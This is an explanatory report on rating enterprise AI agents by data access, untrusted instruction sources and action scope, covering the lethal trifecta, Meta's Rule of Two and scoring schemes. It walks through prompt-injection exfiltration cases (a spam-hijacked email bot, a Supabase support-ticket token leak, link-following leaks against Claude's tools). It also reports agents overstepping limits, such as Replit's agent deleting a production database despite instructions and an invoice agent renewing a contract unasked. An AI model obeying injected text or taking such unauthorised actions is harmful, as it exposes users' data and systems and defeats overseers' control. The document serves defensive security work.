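# Rating enterprise AI tools by data access, instruction sources and action scope: the frameworks and whether they predict incidents

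## What the three questions ask, and what it would mean for them to predict incidents

Risk triage for AI agents means giving each proposed use of an AI tool a quick rating, which determines how much review and control the deployment gets. A common form uses three questions: what data can the tool reach, whose text can steer it, and what can it do? Security teams ask these questions about products that answer customers, write software, process invoices or read an employee's mail.

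Security teams need a quick way to assess AI agents because they face unfamiliar requests and risk harm whether they refuse or approve them. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says security leaders must now rule on uses of agents that did not exist a few months earlier. He writes that refusal leads employees to connect agents on their own, where the security team can't see them and usually can't turn them off, while approval without controls leads to incidents. Many teams also decide with little information. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had permission to do. TechInformed reports another survey, published in a Check Point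 report, of 1,042 security and IT professionals, in which 64% of organisations had agents in pilot or production. Okta sells identity software and Check Point sells security products. Neither figure measures the number of approval requests, so the actual load on review teams is unknown.

### Agents, tools, sessions and credentials

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results, a definition close to the one in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or transferring money. An agent with mail and payment tools can send a refund message and pay the refund, while a chatbot can only draft the message and leave the rest to a person. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations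 for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute NIST, covers only agent systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Triage also has to cover agents that only read data, since they can still expose it.

A session is a stretch of work within one context window, the text available to the model at a given moment, such as the user's request, the documents it has opened and the output of its tools. A hostile document that the agent opens early in a session can still influence a decision near the end. A new session starts with a fresh window, but this does not always remove the influence, because some agents keep memory across sessions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

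Agents prove their identity to other systems with credentials (secret keys, tokens or passwords). Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warns that attackers can steal credentials that are never changed, shared among several agents or badly protected. Credentials also limit what an agent can access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is technically able to do from what it has been authorised to do. Its example is an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing isn't interrupted. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's payment limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

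Prompt injection is an attack that redirects a model's behaviour through instructions hidden in content it reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates it with an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. When the assistant opens the message to summarise it, these instructions enter the context window alongside the user's request, and the model may follow them. Meta calls this an unsolved weakness of all language models. Clinton reports that newer models resist injection much better but that attacks still sometimes succeed.

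### The three questions

Data access means the information and systems an agent can read, including through credentials it can use. A calendar assistant has low data access if it can read only the meetings of the person who asked, and high data access if it can read every meeting in the company. The Australian-led guidance gives the high-access version as a typical case of permissions that organisations grant too broadly.

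Instruction sources are all the people, documents, tools and other agents whose text can influence what the agent does. An agent that reads only its own company's server logs scores low, and one that reads email from any sender scores high. The difference is mostly untrusted content, which Clinton defines as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, the open web, third-party documents and public code repositories. Insiders are still a risk when the score is low. The Australian-led guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to.

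Action scope covers what the agent can change, send, buy, delete or run. An agent that drafts a reply for a person to send has a low action scope, and one that can issue payments or delete a live database that customers depend on has a high one. The name of a connected service is not enough to determine the scope. According to OpenAI's guide, a single connector may allow an agent to search support tickets, change records, send messages outside the company and administer the ticket system, which all carry different risks. Ratings should therefore apply to a specific deployment and its permissions, and two departments using the same product may need different ratings.

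A single feature can sometimes affect the answers to more than one question. A tool that fetches web pages brings in text from strangers, which raises the score for instruction sources. Fetching pages may also widen action scope, because an agent that composes its own web addresses can put private data in an address, sending it to whoever runs the site. For this reason, Meta's hypothetical travel assistant is allowed to visit only addresses returned by trusted sources.

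The field has not settled on these three properties. Willison (2025) named private data, untrusted content and external communication as the dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and Meta's Rule of Two builds on his list. But TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* notes that other analysts choose different trios, with properties including an agent's speed, its ability to pursue long-term aims without checking back and its unpredictable running costs. Some of these describe the model more than the permissions around it, and a reviewer who asks only about data, instructions and actions will not record them.

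### Three uses of a rating

A security team may want a rating to rank deployments by how likely an incident is, so that its few reviewers can start with the most likely. It may want to know the worst that could happen, however unlikely. Or it may want to decide which permissions to remove and which actions should require a person's approval.

Published guidance includes all three kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence. Clinton's statement that an agent with no untrusted content has an agent-specific risk "near zero" is a claim about likelihood, which incident counts could confirm or refute. Meta claims that its rule reduces the severity of security risks, which one can test by examining what a successful attacker could still do. OpenAI proposes that teams compare deployments by "blast radius", the harm still possible after enforced controls, and put stronger controls where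 it is large. That advice could be sound even if blast radius were unrelated to how often incidents occur.

A scheme can serve one of these uses well and another badly. Suppose one agent can delete a production database but runs only twice a year with an engineer watching, while another edits the staff handbook all day unattended. A team worried about the worst case should rank the database agent first, while a team estimating how many incidents to expect may well rank the handbook agent first. Or suppose every agent in a company can read customer records. They would all score the same on data access, so the score couldn't help rank them, but the team would still learn which permission to narrow.

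Clinton's account of Anthropic's own incident-response agent describes a case where limits on the agent's access and actions contained the risk, even though a forecast of its behaviour would have failed. The agent could read production logs containing no personal data, post in the company's internal Slack channels and create new documents. It could not edit, delete or contact anything outside the company, and the security team judged the risk acceptable. In November 2025 the team replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human was present, the agent then found the cause of a fault and asked another agent over Slack to write the repair, which a person reviewed before it went into production. The worst outcome Clinton could see from the new behaviour was a proposed code change that included a line from a production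 log. This is one company's account of its own system, but it gives a reason to count whatever other agents will do at an agent's request as part of that agent's action scope.

### What prediction would mean

The claim that a rating predicts incidents is a claim about counts. For example, an organisation might rate 1,000 deployments high or low before launch, follow them all for a year and find that 20 had an incident. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

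| | Incident within the year | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 14 | 186 | 200 |
| Rated low | 6 | 794 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all deployments that had an incident, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines sensitivity and specificity, two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that the test marks as positive, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it marks as negative, here 794 of 980, or 81%.

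The positive likelihood ratio combines the two. It divides sensitivity by the false positive fraction, which is one minus specificity:

positive likelihood ratio = 0.70 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 3.7

A high rating is therefore 3.7 times as common among deployments that later have an incident as among those that do not. The negative likelihood ratio, which makes the same comparison for low ratings, is (1 − 0.70) / 0.81 ≈ 0.37. Doctors use these ratios to revise a probability after a test result, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains, and a security team could do the same. Before the rating, the odds of an incident are 20 to 980. A high rating multiplies those odds by 3.7, giving 14 to 186, or a probability of 7%. A low rating multiplies them by 0.37, giving 6 to 794, or 0.75%.

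So a deployment with a high rating is about nine times as likely to have an incident as one with a low rating, but because incidents are rare, 93 of every 100 high ratings are still not followed by one. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well software can detect intruders. At a lower base rate of 2 in 1,000, with the same likelihood ratio, a high rating would mean only about a 0.7% chance of an incident. A 7% chance is a fair reason to review a deployment before others, but a weak reason on its own to forbid it.

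If the scheme instead rates 900 of the 1,000 deployments high, including 18 of the 20 that have incidents, sensitivity rises to 90%. Specificity falls to 10%, because only 98 of the 980 harmless deployments receive a low rating. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* describes a medical test with that ratio as useless. Anyone who looked only at the incidents would still find a high rating in nine out of ten cases and might take it for a strong warning sign. Lists of incidents cannot correct this impression, because they leave out deployments without incidents. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for instance, records events in which agents were actors, targets or sources of harm. It can help fill the table's left-hand column, but the data for deployments without an incident has to come from another source.

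Even a full table would need careful interpretation. If a high rating brings strict controls and the controls work, high-rated deployments will have fewer incidents, and an accurate rating will look like a poor predictor. Closer monitoring has the opposite effect, since a team that watches its high-rated agents will notice incidents there that it misses elsewhere. Usage also affects the counts, because an agent that runs ten thousand sessions a year has more chances to go wrong than one that runs ten. The table also counts a leaked customer database and a damaged spreadsheet as one incident each, so it can be used to test how well a rating ranks the likelihood of incidents, but not how well it bounds the worst outcome.

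### Harm with and without an attacker

An agent can do harm because an attacker manipulated it or because of its own choices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an attack in which red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. This was a demonstration and caused no realised harm, meaning damage to a real party. Wang and colleagues' running example did involve realised harm. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a customer, during a code freeze, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent. It had production credentials and a task that seemed to call for a database change.

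Official and industry definitions also separate attacks from accidents. NIST lists adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors separately from the risk that an uncompromised model does damage. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* divides "rogue actions" into accidental ones, caused by model error, and malicious ones, caused by prompt injection. The malicious employee with the patching agent counts as an attacker because he intended the harm, even though he used an ordinary request.

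Instruction sources matter mainly when someone wants to misuse the agent. Data access and action scope matter whether or not there is an attacker, because they limit the damage from mistakes as well as hijackings. Meta says explicitly that satisfying its rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes. This may be a large exclusion, since 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied had no attacker. Their cases come from published reports, which may over-represent embarrassing mistakes and miss quiet thefts, so the proportion among all incidents could be quite different.

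Suppose, in the invented table, that attackers caused 8 of the 20 incidents, all 8 in deployments with a high rating. The other 12 came from the agents' own choices, and only 6 of those were in deployments with a high rating. The likelihood ratio is then about 5.2 for attacks and about 2.5 for the agents' own choices. For a team mainly worried about agents' mistakes, the rating would be considerably less useful than the pooled figure of 3.7 suggests.

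## The argument from attack paths: why the combination matters

Reviewers ask about data, instructions and actions together because an attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs all three. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made this argument in the June 2025 post that named the lethal trifecta. Language models are useful, he writes, because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. But they also follow instructions that do not come from their user. A model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading.

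In Willison's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and a sentence on the page claims that the user wants the agent to retrieve private data and email it to the attacker. The agent may well obey. The theft succeeds only if the agent reads the attacker's sentence, can open private data and can send data somewhere the attacker controls. Willison concludes that people who combine tools for themselves should avoid giving one agent all three abilities.

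Agents acquire the combination easily. A mailbox tool alone can supply it, because strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private messages and the agent can send replies. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that could read problem reports anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. In other cases the combination comes from two tools that look harmless separately. Loading an image or getting the user to click a link can leak data just as fetching a web page can. A reviewer therefore has to rate together everything an agent can use in one session.

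*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides direct evidence for the premise that models confuse their user's instructions with a stranger's. Developers mark each stretch of text with its role, such as the user's request, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as the user's text. The classifier still gave sentences in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, and only a 2% probability of being the user's. Inside that model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, style affected how the role was represented more than the marker did,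 and an attacker can choose the style. The researchers found similar confusion in other models.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness to hijack all 13 of the leading models tested at least once, in a competition run by Gray Swan, which sells AI security. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that preventing such attacks is impossible in the general case. A reader commented under his post that an architecture that does not process everything as a single undifferentiated stream might escape the problem. The trifecta argument does not depend on Schneier's claim, because it assumes only that today's models sometimes fail and that attackers can keep trying.

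### Removing a connection and filtering attacks

A company can make hostile instructions less likely to work through training, warnings in the prompt or software that scans incoming text. Or it can remove one of the connections the theft depends on.

Suppose an agent reads hostile email and can open the customer database, but the network blocks every outgoing message and web request. An attacker who gains complete control of the model could have it read every customer record and still receive none of the data. This holds whatever the model does, so nobody has to estimate how often it resists attacks. However, something other than the model must do the blocking, such as a firewall or a credential that lacks the permission. If the company only tells the model in its prompt not to send data outside, the model still can, and safety depends on whether it follows that instruction.

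Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, makes this a design principle for agents that manage computing clusters. The threat model assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker full control over which tools the agent uses and how, and the design requires every control to hold even then. The paper contains no measurements, so it supports the logic of containment but cannot show how well containment works in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise separates screening, which looks for hostile content, from containment, which concerns what a hijacked process can still reach.

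Software can apply the idea automatically. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an example company bars agents from combining access to its database with the ability to send external email or make web requests. If an agent's proposed permissions include both, the software removes the outgoing one. The rule applies whether or not the agent reads untrusted content, which amounts to assuming that it always might.

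A filter offers a different kind of protection. If it lets through a fraction p of attacks, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, p is 0.01, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 1% is realistic, since Anthropic reported that success rate for an adaptive attacker and described it as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A filter that stops 99.9% of attacks would reduce the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it would again be about 63%, and each attempt takes an attacker little more effort than sending another email. Willison (2026), in his running notes on the trifecta, calls even 99% a failing grade in application security.

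The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts often aren't independent. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times to a filter that always returns the same result for it, the chance of success stays at 1%. If the filter misses exactly one of 100 phrasings and the attacker tries all 100, success is certain.

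Measured success rates tend to climb more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Independence would imply a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured figure as 63%. Schneier's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are 3.1% for one attempt and 20% within 15, compared with 38% under independence. A likely explanation is that some test scenarios are hard to break however often someone tries.

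The formula can also understate the danger, because a determined attacker learns from each failure. *Prompt injection*, a series of posts by Willison (2025), summarises a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers who kept revising their attempts broke all 12 published defences they tested. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

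Defences have improved since then. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Willison reported Anthropic's claim that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against recent models in Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode where software decides whether the agent's actions may proceed. That result doesn't rule out a small success rate. If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit would be about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The real rate may be far lower, but the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they provide less information than 720 independent attempts would. Willison accepts that attacks have become much harder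 but still advises against systems in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Removing connections also has a weakness, because somebody has to find them all first. Anthropic designed Claude's web tool so that it could not visit addresses the model had made up, which should have stopped it from putting private data in an address. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. In January Willison had described a demonstration attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which could contact only a short list of web domains. Anthropic's own domain was on the list, so the attack had the agent upload files there,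 to the attacker's account.

In both cases the restriction worked as designed, but its designers had missed a path. Anthropic fixed the web tool by stopping it from following links in pages it had fetched. Closing a missed path for good is easier than eliminating the last 1% of a filter's failures, but until someone finds the path, the company wrongly believes it has a guarantee.

### Meta's Rule of Two

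Meta turned the argument into a design rule in October 2025. The rule covers three properties: an agent can "process untrustworthy inputs" (A), "have access to sensitive systems or private data" (B), or "change state or communicate externally" (C). Changing state means altering, for example, a file, a setting or an account. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

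Some tasks need all three, and developers cannot always split them by starting a new session with a fresh context window. When they cannot, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta hopes other AI systems will eventually be able to do some of this supervising. That would weaken the guarantee, because a supervising model can also make mistakes, and the arithmetic for filters would apply to it too.

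An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses its ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages, with any hidden instructions, are still in the context window. If the agent could communicate again after reading internal files, it would have all three properties at once. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but property C also covers changes of state. The agent would also have to lose its ability to alter internal systems, or a hidden instruction could still make it damage them.

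Memory also makes the rule harder to apply. One security researcher, annotating Meta's post, asked whether changing state includes the agent's own internal state. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it. The next day, a new session has no web access, but it can read the note, open internal files and send email. The attacker's text has now reached an agent that can read private data and send it out. For the rule to hold, a team would have to treat anything an agent saves after reading untrusted content as untrusted too.

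Meta borrowed the form of its rule from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), Chromium's guidelines in *The Rule Of 2* have told programmers since 2019 to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A programmer can often comply by choosing a safer language. Agent developers have no equivalent choice while every model remains open to injection. If the model is treated as the part that is always unsafe, Chromium's reasoning would allow an agent untrusted inputs or high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule is more permissive because it divides privilege into access and action, and lets an agent combine untrusted input with either one.

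### Email-Bot in three configurations

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that a spam message tricks into forwarding the inbox. It summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies, so it has all three properties.

In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot keeps its access and its ability to act but reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters the context window. The user loses help with every message from a stranger, which may be most of the mail a sales or recruitment team receives. Hostile text can still arrive if an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a stranger's message.

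Removing untrusted input limits an agent less when the task doesn't depend on what strangers have written. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes tasks an agent can do from the trusted parts of a web page, such as filtering a shop's stock for pink shirts, from tasks that require untrusted content, such as reading customer reviews. To use the reviews, the agent questions a separate model, which reads them and can answer only in a restricted format. An Email-Bot built this way could learn that a message is an invoice without reading its text. A hostile message might still make the separate model answer falsely, but it could not insert a new command into the answer.

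The [AC] version of Email-Bot can read and send anything but cannot reach sensitive data or systems. Meta's example is a bot running in a test environment. A successful injection would achieve nothing important, but Email-Bot would also be unable to summarise the user's real inbox, which was its purpose. This arrangement suits other agents better. Meta proposes it for a web research assistant whose browser runs in isolation, with none of the user's accounts logged in.

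An [AB] Email-Bot reads the whole inbox, including the spam, but sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The spam may still hijack the model, but these limits keep it from sending stolen messages to the attacker. The bot stays mostly as useful but takes some of the user's time, and approval protects only users who actually read the drafts. Meta gives the example of someone blindly confirming a warning.

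Limiting an agent to recipients who seem trustworthy can fail too. In May 2026 Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without approval. The agent could include an image hosted on an outside server, and when the user opened the email, the request for the image could carry links to the user's private files to that server.

An assistant can also do more than send mail. In Willison's sample attack, the attacker tells the assistant to forward password-reset emails and then delete them. Controls on sending alone would stop an Email-Bot from forwarding the emails, but it might still delete them.

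Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest property to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He welcomed Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. OpenAI warns that hostile text can still make ChatGPT's answers less accurate in this mode.

### Whether two properties are enough for harm

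The trifecta concerns data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage. Every agent with the full trifecta has Meta's three properties, because private data falls under B and external communication under C. But an agent can have Meta's three properties without the full trifecta. For example, an agent might read support tickets and cancel orders in an internal system, but have no way to send data outside. A hostile ticket could not use it to steal data, but could still cause it to cancel other customers' orders, so Meta's rule would require supervision.

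An agent can also communicate with an attacker by changing state. Willison describes a demonstration against a connector for Supabase, a database service. The attacker submitted a customer support ticket containing instructions for a programming agent to read a table of secret access tokens and add them to the ticket as a new message. The agent wrote only to its own company's database, but the attacker could read the tokens in the ticket.

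Willison welcomed Meta's wider rule because some attacks on agents do worse things than steal data. But Meta's original diagram, which showed the three properties as overlapping circles, labelled each overlap of two "Safe" and the centre "Danger". He objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

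Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. His example was an agent in a tight sandbox, cut off from the systems the company relies on. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

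Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent. If an agent reads strangers' text and can delete a production database, the database counts as a sensitive system, so the agent has three properties and needs supervision. Designers can also check whether the agent is isolated from production. But a reviewer must decide in advance which systems are sensitive, and two reviewers may disagree. For example, a company might not think of its social media account as sensitive, even though a hijacked agent could post from it.

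The reply also covers only the security of the agent's user, not harm to other people. Meta's web research assistant satisfies the rule because it has no sensitive access, but it can fill in forms and send many requests to arbitrary sites. An attacker who hijacked it could flood someone else's website with false submissions.

An agent with untrusted input and private data can also do harm without taking any action, if a person acts on its answer. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but a fraudulent invoice could lead an accounts assistant to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. If a clerk trusts the summary and pays, the company loses the money. So the revised label is more accurate than the original, and a reviewer should not assume that the worst outcome is small because an agent has only two of the properties.

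### Harms outside the rule

Meta says its rule does not address agents' mistakes, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), excessive privileges, the spread of spam or the help that agents give to attackers. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting only the permissions a job requires.

These exclusions matter most for an agent with trusted inputs, sensitive access and the power to act. The rule allows such an agent to work unsupervised. Meta's example is an internal programming agent that changes production systems with as little human involvement as possible. It meets the rule by filtering out material from untrusted authors, with people reviewing anything the filter blocks by mistake. This agent would be hard for strangers to hijack, but it could still do great damage by misunderstanding an engineer.

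An ordinary request can lead an agent to act harmfully. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports 437 harmless-sounding variations on requests that led an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku to do harm. In 100 of them, the request stressed a clean, tidy or minimal result, and the agent deleted things like source files and backups as clutter. The researchers were searching for failures, so the figures don't measure how often such requests go wrong in normal use.

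Data can also leak without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a cooperative agent may carry a sensitive value from one tool to another while doing its job. For example, an agent answering a supplier's question might attach an internal price list because it looked relevant.

Podala Narasimha's threat model includes model errors that involve no attacker, and Podala Narasimha proposes that the cluster's own server refuse any agent's request to delete a running service, whether the agent is hijacked or confused. Likewise, an agent with no outgoing channel cannot send the price list. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent would not have prevented either mistake. Dropping any one of the three properties satisfies Meta's rule, but a reviewer who worries about accidents as well as attacks should prefer to restrict what the agent can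 reach or do.

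## How published schemes turn the questions into ratings

Meta's rule determines only whether an agent may work unsupervised. A company with two hundred agents and four reviewers needs more, such as an order in which to review the agents and a set of controls for each. Since 2025, AI developers, a cloud provider, a university and several governments have published schemes to help. The schemes differ in what questions reviewers must answer, whether the answers describe a whole deployment or a single risk, and how the answers become a rating. They also differ in what the company must do with the rating and when it must rate the agent again.

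### Questions without a score

Clinton asks four questions about each use case that reaches Anthropic's review process: what untrusted content the agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how large the blast radius is if the agent is misaligned, and what the security team can observe. He suggests a quick estimate of the blast radius, "scope X severity". Scope runs from one file to the whole organisation, and severity rises from an anomaly to an annoyance, a data exposure and then a true incident. He gives no numbers for either, so reviewers can't multiply them.

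The question about observation is separate from those about data, instructions and actions. Reviewers check whether the logs distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, and whether they are sent to the system the security team uses to investigate incidents. Good logs affect how long any harm continues, though they don't limit what an agent can do at first.

Clinton doesn't combine the answers. He wants reviewers to find the conditions under which they would approve a use, "not to produce a verdict". Those conditions follow from a principle he calls least agency, which is to grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Anthropic then enables the agent for a small group, watches what it does and expands access. Clinton sets no date for repeating the questions, but he considers quarterly reviews too slow and advises teams to plan for the models they will have in six months.

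One answer does work as a rating by itself. Clinton says that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, its agent-specific risk is "near zero" and the team should move quickly. This is nearly true by definition for prompt injection by outsiders, because their text never reaches the model. It is much harder to defend for agent-specific risk as a whole. Clinton himself writes that the most likely threat for many organisations is a data leak from personal agents that connect separate systems without enough oversight, and he lists prompt injection as a further concern. Such a leak needs no hostile text. Anthropic's incident-response agent also took in nothing untrusted, yet a new model led it to recruit another agent. The limits on its actions kept this harmless, but a reviewer who stopped at the first question would have approved the agent without checking them.

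OpenAI gives reviewers two concepts for assessing a deployment besides blast radius, which it calls "effective" because it takes enforced controls into account. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

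The invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription shows how reachable surface differs from maximum completed effect. The agent can reach the payment system, and if nothing interrupts it, the most it can complete is a new contract. According to OpenAI, conventional software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules, and an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask. OpenAI's remedy is an approval step outside the agent that lets routine invoices through and sends new commitments to a person. The agent can still reach the payment system, but the most it can complete alone is a routine payment.

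Reviewers also list outcomes that would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect, and low-trust inputs that could influence the agent's plan. OpenAI has no formula for combining the answers. Teams prioritise deployments by effective blast radius and require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. They review a deployment again when it gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new place to run. A supplier's update can also require another review, because it may give a read-only connector write access.

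OpenAI recommends using effective blast radius and completed effect to grade the severity of incidents too. A company that did this could compare what its reviewers expected with what happened, though OpenAI presents no such comparison.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends limits on the use of agents instead of scoring them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led this joint government guidance, and its US co-authors are the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The guidance sorts the risks of an agentic system into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools connect) and accountability. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations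 still need a way to decide which tasks are low-risk.

ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter about when to check again. In one of their scenarios, a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also warn against software that checks permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. On this view, software should check access every time the agent acts, however often people review the deployment.

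### Ladders and grids

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts agents into four scopes. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* distinguishes agency, the range of actions an agent may take, from autonomy, its freedom to act without human intervention. A scheduling assistant illustrates the steps:

- In Scope 1 it reads calendars and suggests times.
- In Scope 2 it prepares an invitation and waits for approval.
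- In Scope 3 it books a meeting at a person's request, without asking again.
- In Scope 4 it reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a slot although nobody asked it to.

Each scope has controls in six areas: identity, stored data and memory, logging, safeguards around the agent and model, limits on action, and coordination with other systems. For example, AWS expects user authentication and read-only permissions in Scope 1, and continuous identity checks and automated containment in Scope 4. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter overview, uses the scopes to classify use cases and sets no interval for reclassifying them. Changing who starts or approves an agent's work would move the agent to another scope.

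Agency and autonomy rise together on this ladder, although AWS notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, separates them. Huang also chairs a project to score the severity of AI vulnerabilities at OWASP, a software security organisation, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published his article. His first axis gives 1 point to agents that only read, 2 to agents that only write and 3 to agents that do both. His second gives 1 to 3 points for independence from human approval. (Huang calls this axis "agency", though it corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy.) The risk score is the product:

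risk score = data operations × independence

The possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Standard controls are enough for most uses that score 1 or 2. At 3 or 4 the company needs better monitoring, at 6 it needs its leadership's approval, and at 9 it needs a comprehensive security programme in which AI helps oversee the agent. Every new agent spends its first 30 to 90 days as a read-only tool under close supervision. Security leaders then approve each step, which adds either independence or new operations but not both. Huang also recommends quarterly assessments.

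Huang's own examples show a problem with multiplying the scores. A fraud-detection agent that reads millions of transactions a day without approval scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that only writes, and needs approval for every change, scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang argues that the fraud agent is "inherently lower risk" because it can't change anything. The formula gives the opposite order because it treats writing as twice as risky as reading, and full independence as three times as risky as close supervision. Nothing in the article supports those ratios, and the order would reverse if writing scored 4 instead of 2.

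Data sensitivity is also missing from the formula, so an agent that reads the lunch menu and one that reads medical records can have the same score. Huang lists sensitivity among the factors a company should consider when choosing a scope.

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* puts more weight on data. The university assigns each AI system to a low, moderate or high tier before deployment. A low-tier system might only search and summarise low-risk data. A moderate one might use internal business data and a few tools within a defined workflow. The criteria for the high tier include tool calls that affect administrative, high-risk or health data, operation across important systems without human oversight, and actions that people can't easily reverse.

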